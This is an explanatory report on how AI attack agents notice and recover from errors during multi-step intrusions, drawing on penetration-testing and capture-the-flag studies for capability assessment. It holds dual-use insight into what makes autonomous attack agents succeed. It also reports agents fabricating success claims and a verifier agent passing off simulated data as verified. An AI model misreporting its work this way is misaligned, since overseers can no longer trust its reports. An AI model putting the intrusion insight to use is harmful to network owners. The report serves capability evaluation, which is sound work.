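# How AI agents recover from errors during multi-step cyberattacks

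## What error recovery means in a cyberattack

AI agents can now carry out large parts of a computer intrusion without a person directing each move. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result, and choosing the next action until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. Intrusions seldom go as expected. Commands fail, attack programs crash, stolen passwords are out of date, and the network isn't laid out as the agent assumed. Error recovery means noticing that an action failed or an expectation was wrong, finding out why, and changing course so the work can continue.

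Error recovery matters to people who assess dangerous capabilities because an attack on a company network can take dozens of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. An agent that halts at its first obstacle is much less dangerous than one that finds a way round it. It is harder to establish how often the outcome depends on recovery rather than on the agent's initial plan. Researchers study this question using penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles that end when the agent retrieves a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system), cyber ranges (simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an attack of many dependent steps), and, more recently, records of real campaigns.

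### How an attack agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces through 81 papers how the field developed systems that can act. Early systems such as PentestGPT could reason about an attack and keep track of its phases, but a human operator had to run the commands and copy the results back. In later systems, software called the scaffold gives the model tools it can call itself, the output of those tools, and a memory that lasts through the run.

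In each pass through the loop, or turn, the scaffold sends the model the goal, the record of the work so far and the output of the last command. The model writes some reasoning and the next command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record. A step of the attack, such as getting a working login on a particular server, may take one turn or fifty.

The agent has only that text to work from, which makes recovery harder in two ways. First, the operator who copied results for PentestGPT could see that a program had hung or that a reply looked odd, but an agent gets only what the tool printed, so a command that fails silently can look exactly like one that worked. Second, the record keeps growing, while a model can take in only so much text at once and uses it less well as the amount increases. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and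 colleagues, 2026) describes agents that found login details early in a run and no longer had them when they needed them. The login then fails, and the error message doesn't show the real cause.

### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that provides the usual vocabulary for intrusions. Version 19, dated April 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), sorts attacks on company networks into 15 tactics, which are the goals an intruder pursues at a given moment. Readers need only four of them to follow most of the tests and incidents.

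Reconnaissance is gathering information to plan the attack, such as which machines exist, what software they run, and who uses them. First access (MITRE's "initial access") is getting into the network, for instance through a flaw in an internet-facing program or with a stolen password. Gaining privileges comes next because, as MITRE explains, intruders can often enter and look around with an ordinary account but need higher permissions to do what they came for. Moving between machines, or lateral movement, is necessary because the target is rarely on the machine the intruder first entered. MITRE describes intruders exploring the network to find the target and then passing through several systems and accounts to reach it.

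In real intrusions, attackers repeat these stages rather than completing them once in order. Each time they capture a machine, they look around, gain privileges and move on again. Deng and colleagues describe human testers as searching broadly at first, then deeply along promising paths, while continually deciding which paths to drop.

Some errors are also easier to notice than others, depending on the stage of the attack. A failed attempt at first access is usually obvious, because the agent either gets in or doesn't. Reconnaissance errors are usually harder to notice. Nothing crashes when a scan misses a machine or the agent misreads a version number, and the mistake shows up later, when an attack fails for no apparent reason.

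Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test the skills for one stage of an attack at a time. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that real attacks chain together dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. To test something closer to this, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

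### The four acts of recovery

Other fields define error recovery in a similar way. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of medical agents, describes it as flagging an anomaly, diagnosing its likely causes and then applying corrective steps. In an intrusion, the agent must also check that the correction worked, because if it wrongly counts a step as done, it will build the next ones on it. Recovery therefore involves noticing the error, diagnosing it, revising the approach and checking the result.

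Some of the most detailed evidence on how agents recover from errors comes from outside security. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs in which agents worked at a command line on programming and system-administration tasks. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. A language model drafted the labels and two people reviewed every one. The agents used 2025 models and faced no defender, so the percentages do not carry over to intrusions. However, attack agents follow the same loop and also do much of their work at a command line. Errors were common even in successful runs, 71% of which contained at least one from which the agent recovered.

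In one run, the agent failed to notice an early error. It had to move into a code repository's folder and build a website there, but the command to move failed and printed nothing. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first error message came at turn 23, 21 turns after the mistake. That delay was extreme, but across the failed runs, visible signs typically appeared about ten turns after the decisive error.

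Another agent noticed an error but misdiagnosed it. It tried to set up a shared folder with particular access rights, using a helper program that runs commands with administrator rights. The system returned an error because it could not find the helper program, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. Zhao and colleagues found that repairing the wrong problem was the main activity in 24% of failed runs after they could no longer succeed, and that it accounted for 39% of all the turns wasted in such runs.

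*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence on revising. It used a language model to read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on looking things up and answering questions. In 68 of those runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 41 the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on, and in 7 an agent acted on it. In one of the 19, an agent assigned to verify an answer remarked that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out any run in which an agent used such evidence and succeeded.

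Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs. Signs of error appeared at nearly the same rate in both (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This gap probably overstates the difference in behaviour, because the comparison counts responses throughout a successful run but only those before the point of no return in a failed run. That point often came before any visible sign of error.

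In the folder example, the agent's final check also missed the error. The agent listed the access rights on its new folder, which were all correct, but did not check the folder's location, which was wrong. Some runs end worse, with a false success claim, in which the agent reports that a step worked when it did not. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases the fabrication began at or after the point of no return, so agents mostly did this once a run was already lost.

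### Kinds of response to an error

When an action fails, the agent can repeat it, abandon the whole approach, or do something in between. For example, an agent faces this choice when it finds a password on one machine and a second machine rejects it.

| Response | What changes | After the rejected password |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | Nothing | The agent tries the same login again |
| Changed retry | The action, but not the assumption behind it | It tries the same password under another user name |
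| Environment probing | What the agent knows | It finds out which accounts the second machine has |
| Hypothesis revision | The assumption | It concludes that the password belongs to some other system |
| Pivot | The line of attack | It leaves the login alone and looks for another way in |

(Security people also use "pivot" for passing through one captured machine to reach the next, which is a different thing.)

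Blind retry, or repeating a failed action unchanged, can be the right response when the failure is temporary. For example, a connection may time out, or an attack program may depend on timing and work one time in three. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, has a category called the step loop, which covers only cases where an agent repeats earlier steps without justification. The case for retrying is stronger in a test, where a retry uses up only a turn, than against a live network, where it may also alert a defender.

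Changed retry and hypothesis revision are easy to confuse from outside because both produce a new command after a failed one. Wang and colleagues saw the same confusion within the systems they studied. In one system, a coordinating agent kept a progress record and often flagged that the team was going in circles. The new plan that followed usually changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. An evaluator who counts new commands as adaptation would score those runs too highly.

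Probing the system is often the easiest way for an agent to find out what it needs to know. In the command-line study, the most common cause of decisive errors, at 31%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the system. Zhao and colleagues attributed 58% of decisive errors to the agent ignoring, forgetting or misreading information it could have used, and 33% to missing knowledge or skill. A single query to the system would presumably have prevented many of the errors in the larger group. During an intrusion, the agent may find such information harder to get, because the target's owner has no reason to make the system's state easy to read.

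An agent can pivot too late or too early. Deng and colleagues argue that agents stay too long on bad paths because they cannot estimate whether a path needs 3 steps or 30. An agent that pivots at the first failure abandons routes that were one correction away from working. An agent can also pivot without diagnosing the failure. If the cause is a broken tool, the agent fails again when it uses that tool in the next line of attack.

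### Planning failure and recovery failure

A planning failure is a run that fails because the agent's chosen approach could not work, or because the agent never considered a better one. A recovery failure is a run that fails because the agent missed, misread or mishandled a sign that something had gone wrong. The two can be nearly impossible to tell apart in a log.

Recovery failures can be hard to tell apart from planning failures. For example, an agent might decide during reconnaissance to break in through an old web server, unaware that the owner has patched the flaw without changing the version label. Its exploit crashes. It adjusts the exploit, then tries and adjusts a second one for the same flaw, and runs out of budget after thirty turns. One reader of the log might see thirty errors and call this a failure to recover. Another might call it bad planning, because the agent should have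 tested its first assumption or looked at the mail server. Both readings are reasonable, because the plan could never have worked and this could show up only as repeated crashes, but the fifth crash should also have warned the agent. An agent can also abandon a sound plan over a trivial tool error, and its poor second plan then makes a recovery failure look like bad planning.

Wang and colleagues measured how far symptoms appear from their causes. They separate a fault (the candidate cause) from an error (the resulting wrong state) and a failure (the broken outcome). The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. They also gave each run the labels that researchers commonly use for symptoms, such as "incorrect verification", and traced the underlying faults to their origins. Each label covered between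 4 and 11 different combinations of phase and affected state. Wrong deliberation over the task was among the three most frequent origins for all ten labels, so a run whose label suggests a defect in checking may well have an underlying defect in planning.

People who trace a failure back to its source do not reliably agree on where it began either. For 88 of the runs, human annotators had already marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues' protocol placed the origin at the same step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it was earlier, this was usually because the original plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the step the annotators marked merely acted on it. The numbers are rough, because the two procedures answer slightly different questions and Wang and colleagues report no agreement figures between human readers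 for their own labels. They are still a reason for caution about any statistic that sorts failed attack runs by cause, including Deng and colleagues' division of 200 failed penetration-testing runs between gaps in tools or knowledge and trouble with planning and keeping track of the work.

One partial test is whether the agent could recover by going back to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, they judged that the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. They based these judgements on logs and did not rerun the agents.

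### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows why recovery could matter so much in a long attack. Its probabilities are illustrative assumptions, not experimental results.

Let $p$ be the chance that a step works the first time, and $r$ the chance that the agent repairs a step that did not. A step can end well in two ways: it works at once, or it fails and the agent repairs it. The chance that it ends well is therefore

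$$s = p + (1-p)\,r$$

If the attack consists of $n$ steps, all of them necessary and each independent of the rest, the whole chain succeeds with probability $s^n$. For $n$ = 32, the length of AISI's simulated corporate attack, with a five-step chain for comparison:

| First-time success $p$ | Repair rate $r$ | Step success $s$ | 5 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 59% | 3% |
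| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 77% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 77% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 90% | 52% |

An agent that gets 90% of steps right on the first try and never repairs its errors almost never finishes the long chain. Halving its rate of first-time errors raises its chance of finishing to 19%. If it instead keeps the original error rate but repairs four in five errors, its chance rises to 52%. On the five-step chain, the same repair ability raises the chance only from 59% to 90%, which is one reason short challenges provide little evidence about recovery.

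In the middle rows, an agent that errs half as often gets the same score at every length as an agent that repairs half its errors. The score at each length depends only on the product $(1-p)(1-r)$, the share of steps that fail and stay failed, so we cannot tell from a success rate alone whether an agent makes fewer errors or repairs more of them.

To repair an error, the agent must notice it, diagnose it, revise its approach and check the result. If these four acts are equally reliable and independent, each must succeed about 95% of the time for the repair rate $r$ to reach 0.8. If each succeeds 90% of the time, $r$ falls to 0.66 and the 32-step chain succeeds 33% of the time.

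Real attacks depart from the formula in several ways, some lowering the chance of success and others raising it. Steps depend on one another and differ in difficulty. If 31 steps are certain to succeed and one has a 36% chance, the average step success is still 0.98, but the attack has a 36% chance of succeeding. If difficulty instead varies between targets, so that half of all runs have $s$ = 1 and half have $s$ = 0.96, the average is still 0.98, but the agent succeeds in about 64% of runs.

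The formula also treats every unrepaired step as the end of the attack, but an intruder who cannot get through one server may get through another. An agent with two entirely separate routes, each with a 52% chance of success, would succeed 77% of the time if it had enough time to try both. Networks usually fall between having a single route and having entirely separate ones, with routes that share some steps but not others.

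The formula's most awkward omission is errors that the agent doesn't notice when they happen. In the formula, a step either works or visibly fails, and a failed step comes up for repair immediately. After a silent failure, the agent counts the step as done and carries on, and the problem shows up several steps later in a place that looks unrelated. To repair it, the agent has to find the old mistake and redo all the work that depended on it, so $r$ is lower for these errors than for a crash that prints a clear message.

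## Why 200 penetration-testing runs failed

Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed penetration-testing runs and classified them by cause. In 42% of the runs (Type A), they found that the agent had a workable idea but carried it out badly because it lacked a tool or the knowledge to use it. In the other 58% (Type B), the agent was equipped for the task but failed, which they attribute to weak planning and poor tracking of the work so far. The split matters for forecasts because a developer can add a missing tool fairly quickly, while a tendency to pursue hopeless ideas may be much harder to remove. Many Type B runs failed because the agent didn't change course, so "planning" here includes a good deal of error recovery.

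### Five systems and three sets of targets

Deng and colleagues started from 28 candidate systems published between 2023 and 2025 and ran five whose code was public. One was PentestGPT, which several of the researchers had helped build. AutoPT is a single agent that moves through fixed phases. PentestAgent and VulnBot split the work among several agents, and Cochise specialises in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on company networks. Each system ran with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all four.

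The targets differed mainly in how many steps an attack needs. XBOW is a set of 104 web security challenges that typically take one to three steps. The second set has 13 practice machines, and the agent must take full control of each, starting from a first scan. GOAD (Game of Active Directory) simulates a company network of five machines, and a successful attack takes five to ten linked steps across several of them. Depending on the system and model, the agents solved 27% to 49% of the XBOW challenges and took full control of 4 to 8 of the 13 practice machines. None captured more than 2 of the 5 machines in GOAD.

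### How the researchers sorted the failures

Deng and colleagues took 40 failed runs from each system. Two researchers read them separately, developed categories as they went, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Deng and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed before the discussion.

They sorted a run as Type A when the agent identified a correct attack in its reasoning but wrote malformed commands or misused the tool. They sorted it as Type B when the agent had used its tools successfully earlier in the run, which they took as evidence that it had the means, but still could not find a path to the goal. Each type has subcategories. The last column of this table is this report's interpretation of where recovery comes in.

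| Cause | Share of the 200 runs | What recovery would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Type A: missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% | Correcting the command, or finding another tool |
| Type A: misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | Checking the reading, or looking the fact up |
| Type B: forgotten findings | 18% | Noticing that the run had already produced the missing item |
| Type B: premature commitment | 16% | Leaving a path after repeated failures |
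| Type B: endless reconnaissance | 12% | Noticing a lack of progress when nothing has visibly failed |
| Type B: broken chains | 12% | Checking that the result of one stage reached the next |

A malformed command usually produces an error message, and agents often correct such mistakes. If a run fails because of bad syntax, the agent didn't fix its mistake, possibly over many attempts. In that sense, Type A runs also contain recovery failures, though better documentation might have prevented the original mistake.

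The rule for Type B is also loose. Using a scanning tool successfully shows that an agent can use that tool, but not that it knows the particular fact it will need ten steps later. A run that fails because the agent doesn't know that fact could fit either type. The shares add up to 100%, so each run received only one label.

### Longer tasks fail differently

The causes of failure vary greatly with task length. Deng and colleagues judged that better tools would fix 68% of failures on XBOW, but that 79% of failures on GOAD would persist whatever tools the agent had. A shift like this would be expected from the arithmetic of long attacks.

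The 42% to 58% split therefore depends on how many runs came from each set of targets. Deng and colleagues say they sampled proportionally across the three sets but don't give the numbers. XBOW supplies 104 of the 122 targets, so sampling in proportion to the number of targets would have made at least 58% of the failures Type A, even if every failure elsewhere had been Type B. Equal numbers of runs from each set would produce the published 42% if about 37% of failures on the 13 machines were Type A, which is plausible. The overall split is thus mostly a result of how the sample was chosen. Someone assessing intrusions into company networks should give more weight to the 79%, although it comes from a single simulated network with five machines.

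### How many failures better tools rescued

Deng and colleagues tested their Type A label by giving the original PentestGPT documentation and usage instructions for tools it lacked. Its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, or from about 28 challenges to about 40. The 41% improvement they report is relative to the challenges it had already solved. The gain is about 15% of the challenges it had failed.

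That is far below the 68% of XBOW failures that they expected better tools to resolve. Documentation is only one part of better tooling, and a fuller set of tools in their redesigned agent resolved about 30% of failures on the same challenges. The remaining gap probably arises because an agent that finally gets its command right may next meet an obstacle unrelated to tools, so the run still fails. Classifying failures by their first obstacle will overstate how many runs would succeed without it.

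Some of the failures may also come from the five systems themselves. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) reports tests of ordinary coding agents on the same 104 challenges. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 67% with GPT-5 and no security-specific additions. The five systems in Deng and colleagues' study scored 40% to 49% with GPT-5, even though those scores are the best of three trials. The gap is only a rough measure because the two studies used different set-ups and about 40 of the targets needed repairs before the Codex runs. It still suggests that some of the 200 runs failed because of the scaffold, and that the same model would have done better in a simpler one.

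### Forty-seven attempts and three attempts

Deng and colleagues describe two runs that went wrong in opposite ways. In one, the original PentestGPT had obtained scrambled passwords and tried to recover the originals by guessing. It made 47 attempts with different guesses but the same approach, and all of them failed. One of the scrambled passwords had a peculiarity that made it possible to get in without guessing. The agent's record included this, but by then the record was so long that the model never went back to that information.

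The redesigned agent, PentestGPT v2, broke into the same machine. It keeps a running estimate of how hard each path is, and the estimate rose as its guesses failed, so it looked for alternatives. It then got the fact about the peculiarity from its library of reference documents. Its success required both changing course and knowing that fact, and the experiment can't show which of the two the older agent lacked. Deng and colleagues present the 47 attempts as an example of premature commitment, but a reader who thought the older agent didn't know the fact could reasonably have classified the run as Type A.

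The other run was PentestGPT v2's only failure on the 13 machines. The target used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service and began testing how it responded, but dropped the path after three failed attempts, as its rules require when the difficulty estimate stays high. The estimate rises with repeated failure, and also when the model can't predict how many steps remain, which is nearly always the case with something new. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't use the estimate to distinguish a hard but solvable problem from one that needs a new idea.

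A limit on the number of attempts could not have fixed both runs, because any limit low enough to stop the password guessing in good time would also have cut off the work on the unfamiliar protocol. What the agent learned from each failure matters more than the number of attempts. Early failures against an undocumented protocol are worthwhile because they are one of the few ways to learn how it behaves. After the fortieth failed round of password guessing, an agent learns almost nothing except that guessing is probably the wrong approach.

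Both errors are common elsewhere. *Reveree* (2026) covers 852 failed runs in reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Half of those runs ended when the agent ran out of budget and a quarter when it gave up. One model gave up in 98% of its failures, while another ran out of budget in 95%. The way a run ends doesn't establish why it failed, because an agent that uses its whole budget may have been making slow progress. But models differ so much that an average across them is a poor guide to any one model.

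Stopping early saves money but means fewer recoveries. *Baselines Before Architecture* compared Codex with two other coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, running the same model. OpenCode and Pi stopped exploring sooner than Codex on many of the challenges they failed. Codex solved 70 challenges on the first pass, 13 more than OpenCode and 12 more than Pi, at about 2.3 times the cost. The three programs differ in other ways too, so persistence may not explain the whole difference. Persistence is also expensive when it doesn't work. Codex's failed attempts cost $0.51 on average, compared with $0.15 for its successful ones.

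### Recovery failures inside the planning label

Premature commitment is the clearest example of a planning label that also covers recovery failures. Deng and colleagues define it as pursuing one line of attack in depth without enough reconnaissance, which is a planning failure, but the damage they describe comes from agents that persist indefinitely on unproductive paths. An agent that commits too early but leaves after two failures loses little, so the early choice usually ruins a run only because the agent doesn't revise it. On the 13 machines, the original PentestGPT went an average of 12.4 steps down a path before changing direction, and it made a successful pivot on fewer than half of the machines.

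*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) reviews three stalled runs in detail. The runs used the original PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and a person carried out the agent's commands without making any decisions. All three runs showed fixation, in which the agent keeps varying an unsuccessful tactic without changing its broader approach. In one, the agent got into the machine, then spent about six rounds trying variations of one way to gain higher privileges. In another, it had found the password but mistook a decoy for it, then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. In the third, it repeated analysis it had already done, then misread an important clue and spent the rest of the run pursuing that misreading.

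In each case the record contained findings that pointed to a way forward. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that planning and commitment held these agents back more than memory did. Their descriptions fit a failure to recover from errors just as well, because the agents kept an idea despite repeated signs that it was wrong. Three runs are too few to say how common this is. The labels also required judgement, and Lovelace and colleagues say independent scoring would strengthen them.

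Forgetting is harder to classify because an agent that has lost a password can recover if it realises that it found one earlier and looks it up. A run that fails this way therefore involves both a memory error and a missed repair. Lovelace and colleagues tried to test the importance of memory by giving agents notes on which parts of the target they had already examined. The notes improved no outcomes, but this is weak evidence about the 18% of runs that Deng and colleagues attribute to forgetting. A newer autonomous version of PentestGPT, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three practice machines with or without notes and never repeated earlier discovery work, so the notes had no lost information to restore. The older version received notes only when attacking a machine that it always solved, with or without them.

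Endless reconnaissance is the most plausible example of a planning failure. Lovelace and colleagues ran the newer system three times with Claude Opus 5 on a harder machine that needed a longer chain of steps. Each run reached its limit of 60 decisions without gaining access. Nearly all of the 56 to 59 tasks in each run gathered information or tested possible weaknesses. Two runs recorded no exploitation attempts, and the other recorded four, all unsuccessful. The agent never repeated a task with the same objective, and it returned to a service only after finding new evidence. An agent in this position gets no error message, so it has to notice for itself that the information it gathers isn't leading to access. The usual tests of recovery don't measure this ability.

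So at least part of the 16% attributed to premature commitment and part of the 18% attributed to forgetting are recovery failures. The share of recovery failures among broken chains is unknown. The published categories don't allow a more exact figure, which would require going back to the 200 records and marking when the first contrary evidence appeared and what the agent did next.

### The claim that Type B fell from 58% to 27%

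Deng and colleagues say the root cause of all Type B failures is that agents can't judge how hard a path is. As support, they report that adding difficulty assessment cut the rate of Type B failures from 58% to 27% while the Type A rate stayed the same. This result appears only in the paper's introduction, without a table or a description of the experiment, so readers must work out what the percentages refer to.

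The figures after the change, 42% Type A and 27% Type B, make sense only as fractions of the original 200 failed runs. They add up to 69%, so they can't be shares of the failures that remained. They can't be shares of all runs, including successes, because the original 42% and 58% add up to 100%, which would mean that every run failed. On the first reading, Type B failures fell from 116 runs to 54, while Type A stayed at 84. The other 62 runs, or 31%, would have become successes. Type B would still make up 39% of the remaining failures.

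Even on this reading, the claim is weak evidence for a single root cause, since nearly half of the Type B failures remain. Repeating only failed runs is also a problem, because some would succeed on a second try without any change. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each of two identical passes, but only 59 of them were the same. It solved 11 (32%) of the 34 challenges it had failed the first time. Codex is a different agent, so this doesn't show that chance explains the 31%. But an experiment that reran failed runs would need a comparison group that got a second try without the difficulty assessment.

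The unchanged Type A rate is also odd. If Deng and colleagues reran the agents, a few Type A runs should have succeeded by luck, lowering the rate. Other runs that no longer got lost should have gone further and failed on a tool error instead, raising it. The two effects could have cancelled out, but the paper doesn't give enough information to check.

Deng and colleagues also built the new planner, and their classification favours it because the two categories are problems that ordinary engineering solves and problems that call for a new planner. They say they classified the runs before trying any intervention, which is some protection against bias, but they don't say whether the two people who read the records knew what the planner would be designed to fix. The single-cause explanation also fits forgetting poorly, because an agent that has lost a password needs its notes more than an estimate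 of difficulty. PentestGPT v2 has a separate memory component for this purpose.

### The MazeRunner failure classes

In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used different categories to sort a more recent set of failures. They compared their own agent, also called MazeRunner, with PentestGPT v2 and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Each agent ran with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on ten practice machines released between February and April 2026, too late for the models to have seen solutions in training. The agent failed to gain full control of the machine in 56 of the 60 runs. Li and colleagues read all 56 and allowed more than one cause per run. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs.

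| Failure class | What the agent did | MazeRunner (17 runs) | Claude Code (20 runs) | PentestGPT v2 (19 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Pursued a wrong or imagined line of attack despite having enough clues, and never recovered | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Clue forgetting | Lost information it had already found | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Premature abandonment | Found a workable path, then stopped or switched before completing it | 4 | 6 | 2 |
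| Code or payload failure | Wrote or downloaded attack code that didn't work | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Information retrieval failure | Failed to find necessary facts through searches or scanning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Planning error is the largest class, with 29 of the 56 runs. Li and colleagues count a run there only if the agent had enough clues or feedback and went off course "without subsequent recovery", so an agent that made an equally bad plan and then corrected it would not appear in the class. They describe one run, though, in which the plan itself was the main problem. On one of the two hardest machines, MazeRunner responded to each failure by trying another of the attacks most commonly used against that kind of network, and it never considered the unusual one that would have succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' preference for common solutions.

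Premature abandonment accounts for 12 runs and has no counterpart among Deng and colleagues' categories. The agent that gave up on the unfamiliar protocol after three attempts would fit this category. Li and colleagues connect this behaviour to bad diagnosis, because agents often blame a failure on something unrelated and abandon an approach that needed only a small correction. The categories Li and colleagues use don't include endless reconnaissance, which Deng and colleagues found in 12% of runs. An evaluator who used only one scheme would miss a kind of failure that the other includes.

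Failures of attack code were most common in MazeRunner, the agent that performed best overall. Li and colleagues suggest that it got further and so reached more of the difficult technical steps, though they caution that this isn't a controlled result. In line with their explanation, 7 of MazeRunner's 17 failed runs had at least gained an ordinary user's access to the machine, compared with 4 of 20 for Claude Code and 4 of 19 for PentestGPT v2. When agents get better at avoiding one kind of failure, more of their runs last long enough to fail in another way, so a rising share of code failures can be a sign of progress.

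The choice of model affected some classes of failure much more than others. Planning errors occurred in 14 of the 28 failed runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15 of the 28 with DeepSeek-V3.2, while code failures occurred in 7 Sonnet runs and 14 DeepSeek runs. These counts give some support to Deng and colleagues' view that navigation failures depend less on the model than technical ones do, although they cover only two models. Abandonment, which occurred in 9 Sonnet runs and 3 DeepSeek runs, is evidence against that view.

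PentestGPT v2 was meant to improve planning, but it does poorly on planning in this comparison, with planning errors in 13 of its 19 failed runs. Li and colleagues also say that its published scores were inflated because the agent could search the web and find other people's solutions to the targets. But they had a rival system to promote, and they sorted the failures by hand without reporting how well different readers agreed. They may also have tested a different program from the one in the original paper. They describe PentestGPT v2 as a derivative of Claude Code that creates sub-agents while it runs, whereas Deng and colleagues describe a single agent with its own search procedure.

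## Experiments that supply the plan or take over the execution

Deng and colleagues worked out why runs failed by reading the records afterwards. Changing one thing about a run and checking whether the agent then succeeds can give stronger evidence of the cause. If the agent succeeds when given a plan, its own planning was the limit. If it succeeds when software handles the low-level commands, the limit was execution, which includes recovering from failed commands.

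One weakness of this reasoning is that either kind of help may rescue the same run. Suppose an agent picks a difficult way into a web server and writes faulty attack code, while missing an easy way in through the mail server. A plan that targets the mail server would rescue the run, and so would software that writes working attack code. Other runs need both. These experiments therefore measure which kind of help would have been enough, and a failure may not have a single cause.

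### Cybench's guided runs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional competitions, in two modes. In the unguided mode, the agent gets the challenge and up to 15 turns. In the guided mode, it gets a series of questions leading towards the solution, such as which file contains the login details, with up to five turns and one answer for each. The last question always asks for the hidden string, so its score can be compared with the unguided score.

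Guidance barely helped. With one attempt per challenge, the eight models together succeeded in 31 of 320 attempts without guidance and 35 with it. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without guidance, fell from 17.5% to 15.0%, a difference of one challenge, while GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, a difference of two.

Taken at face value, this suggests that execution or knowledge limited the agents. The clearest example is the hardest challenge, a cryptography problem that took the fastest human team nearly 25 hours. The questions pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out.

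The turn limits make the result harder to interpret, though. A guided agent often had more turns in total, but only five for the final step, so it had few chances to correct a failed attempt. In both modes, the agents also kept only their last three turns in memory.

Besides supplying a plan, guidance could correct errors that the agent hadn't noticed. In one example, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer when asked which file contained a flaw. The next question named the file, and GPT-4o answered the remaining questions correctly and retrieved the string. Guidance also divides a challenge into shorter pieces, which are easier to finish. All of these effects should have raised the guided scores, but the scores hardly moved. This is fairly good evidence that the questions didn't supply what these agents lacked most.

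Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per challenge with each of four scaffolds. Counting the best attempt, the two models solved 51 of 320 cases unguided and 64 guided. The count rose from 12 to 19 out of 80 with the one scaffold that let the agent work in an interactive terminal, and by two with each of the other three. A plan may help an agent more when it has better means of acting on the plan, but a gain of seven is small, and GPT-4o had done unusually badly with that scaffold when unguided.

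These results are out of date. In 2024, no unguided agent solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes. TakeOverBench, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists 13% for GPT-4o and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. Scoring has also changed. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 37 of the 40 challenges and reported results for 1, 10 and 30 tries. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which uses Cybench to study cost, GPT-5.5 found most of its solutions below the lower spending limit, while Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained from a larger budget. Someone would have to rerun the guided mode with current models to find out whether a plan would still make so little difference.

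### Incalmo's forty networks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) leaves the planning to the model and takes over the execution. The system offers the model five actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. Ordinary programs carry out each action and return the results or errors, and the model then chooses the next action. Incalmo also keeps a database of what the agent has learned about the network and can list possible routes to a target.

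Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They designed ten by hand, based on earlier research and real breaches, and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. The agent's goal was to steal data in ten of the networks and to take full control of key machines in the rest. All the vulnerabilities were already known, and no defender responded. For comparison, the same model attacked the same networks from a plain command line, with instructions the researchers wrote with an expert from a leading model developer.

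With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks and the plain command line on 3. This measure of success is lenient, since capturing one important machine or dataset in any of five trials counts. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks, and on 9 it captured everything of value across the five trials combined. The plain command line never captured more than 24% of what a network held.

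Singer and colleagues read the logs of the command-line agent and compared them with solutions they had written. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the agent's tasks had nothing to do with any successful attack. It guessed passwords, hunted for misconfigured files and attacked services that had no flaw. PentestGPT often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own machine. These are mostly planning errors.

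Between 6% and 41% of tasks were relevant but wrongly executed, usually because an attack program or a network scan was faulty. The paper's main text gives this range as a share of the relevant tasks, but a caption gives it as a share of all tasks. If the main text is right, most relevant tasks worked, but if the caption is right, failures may have outnumbered successes in some settings, which would make execution a much bigger part of the problem.

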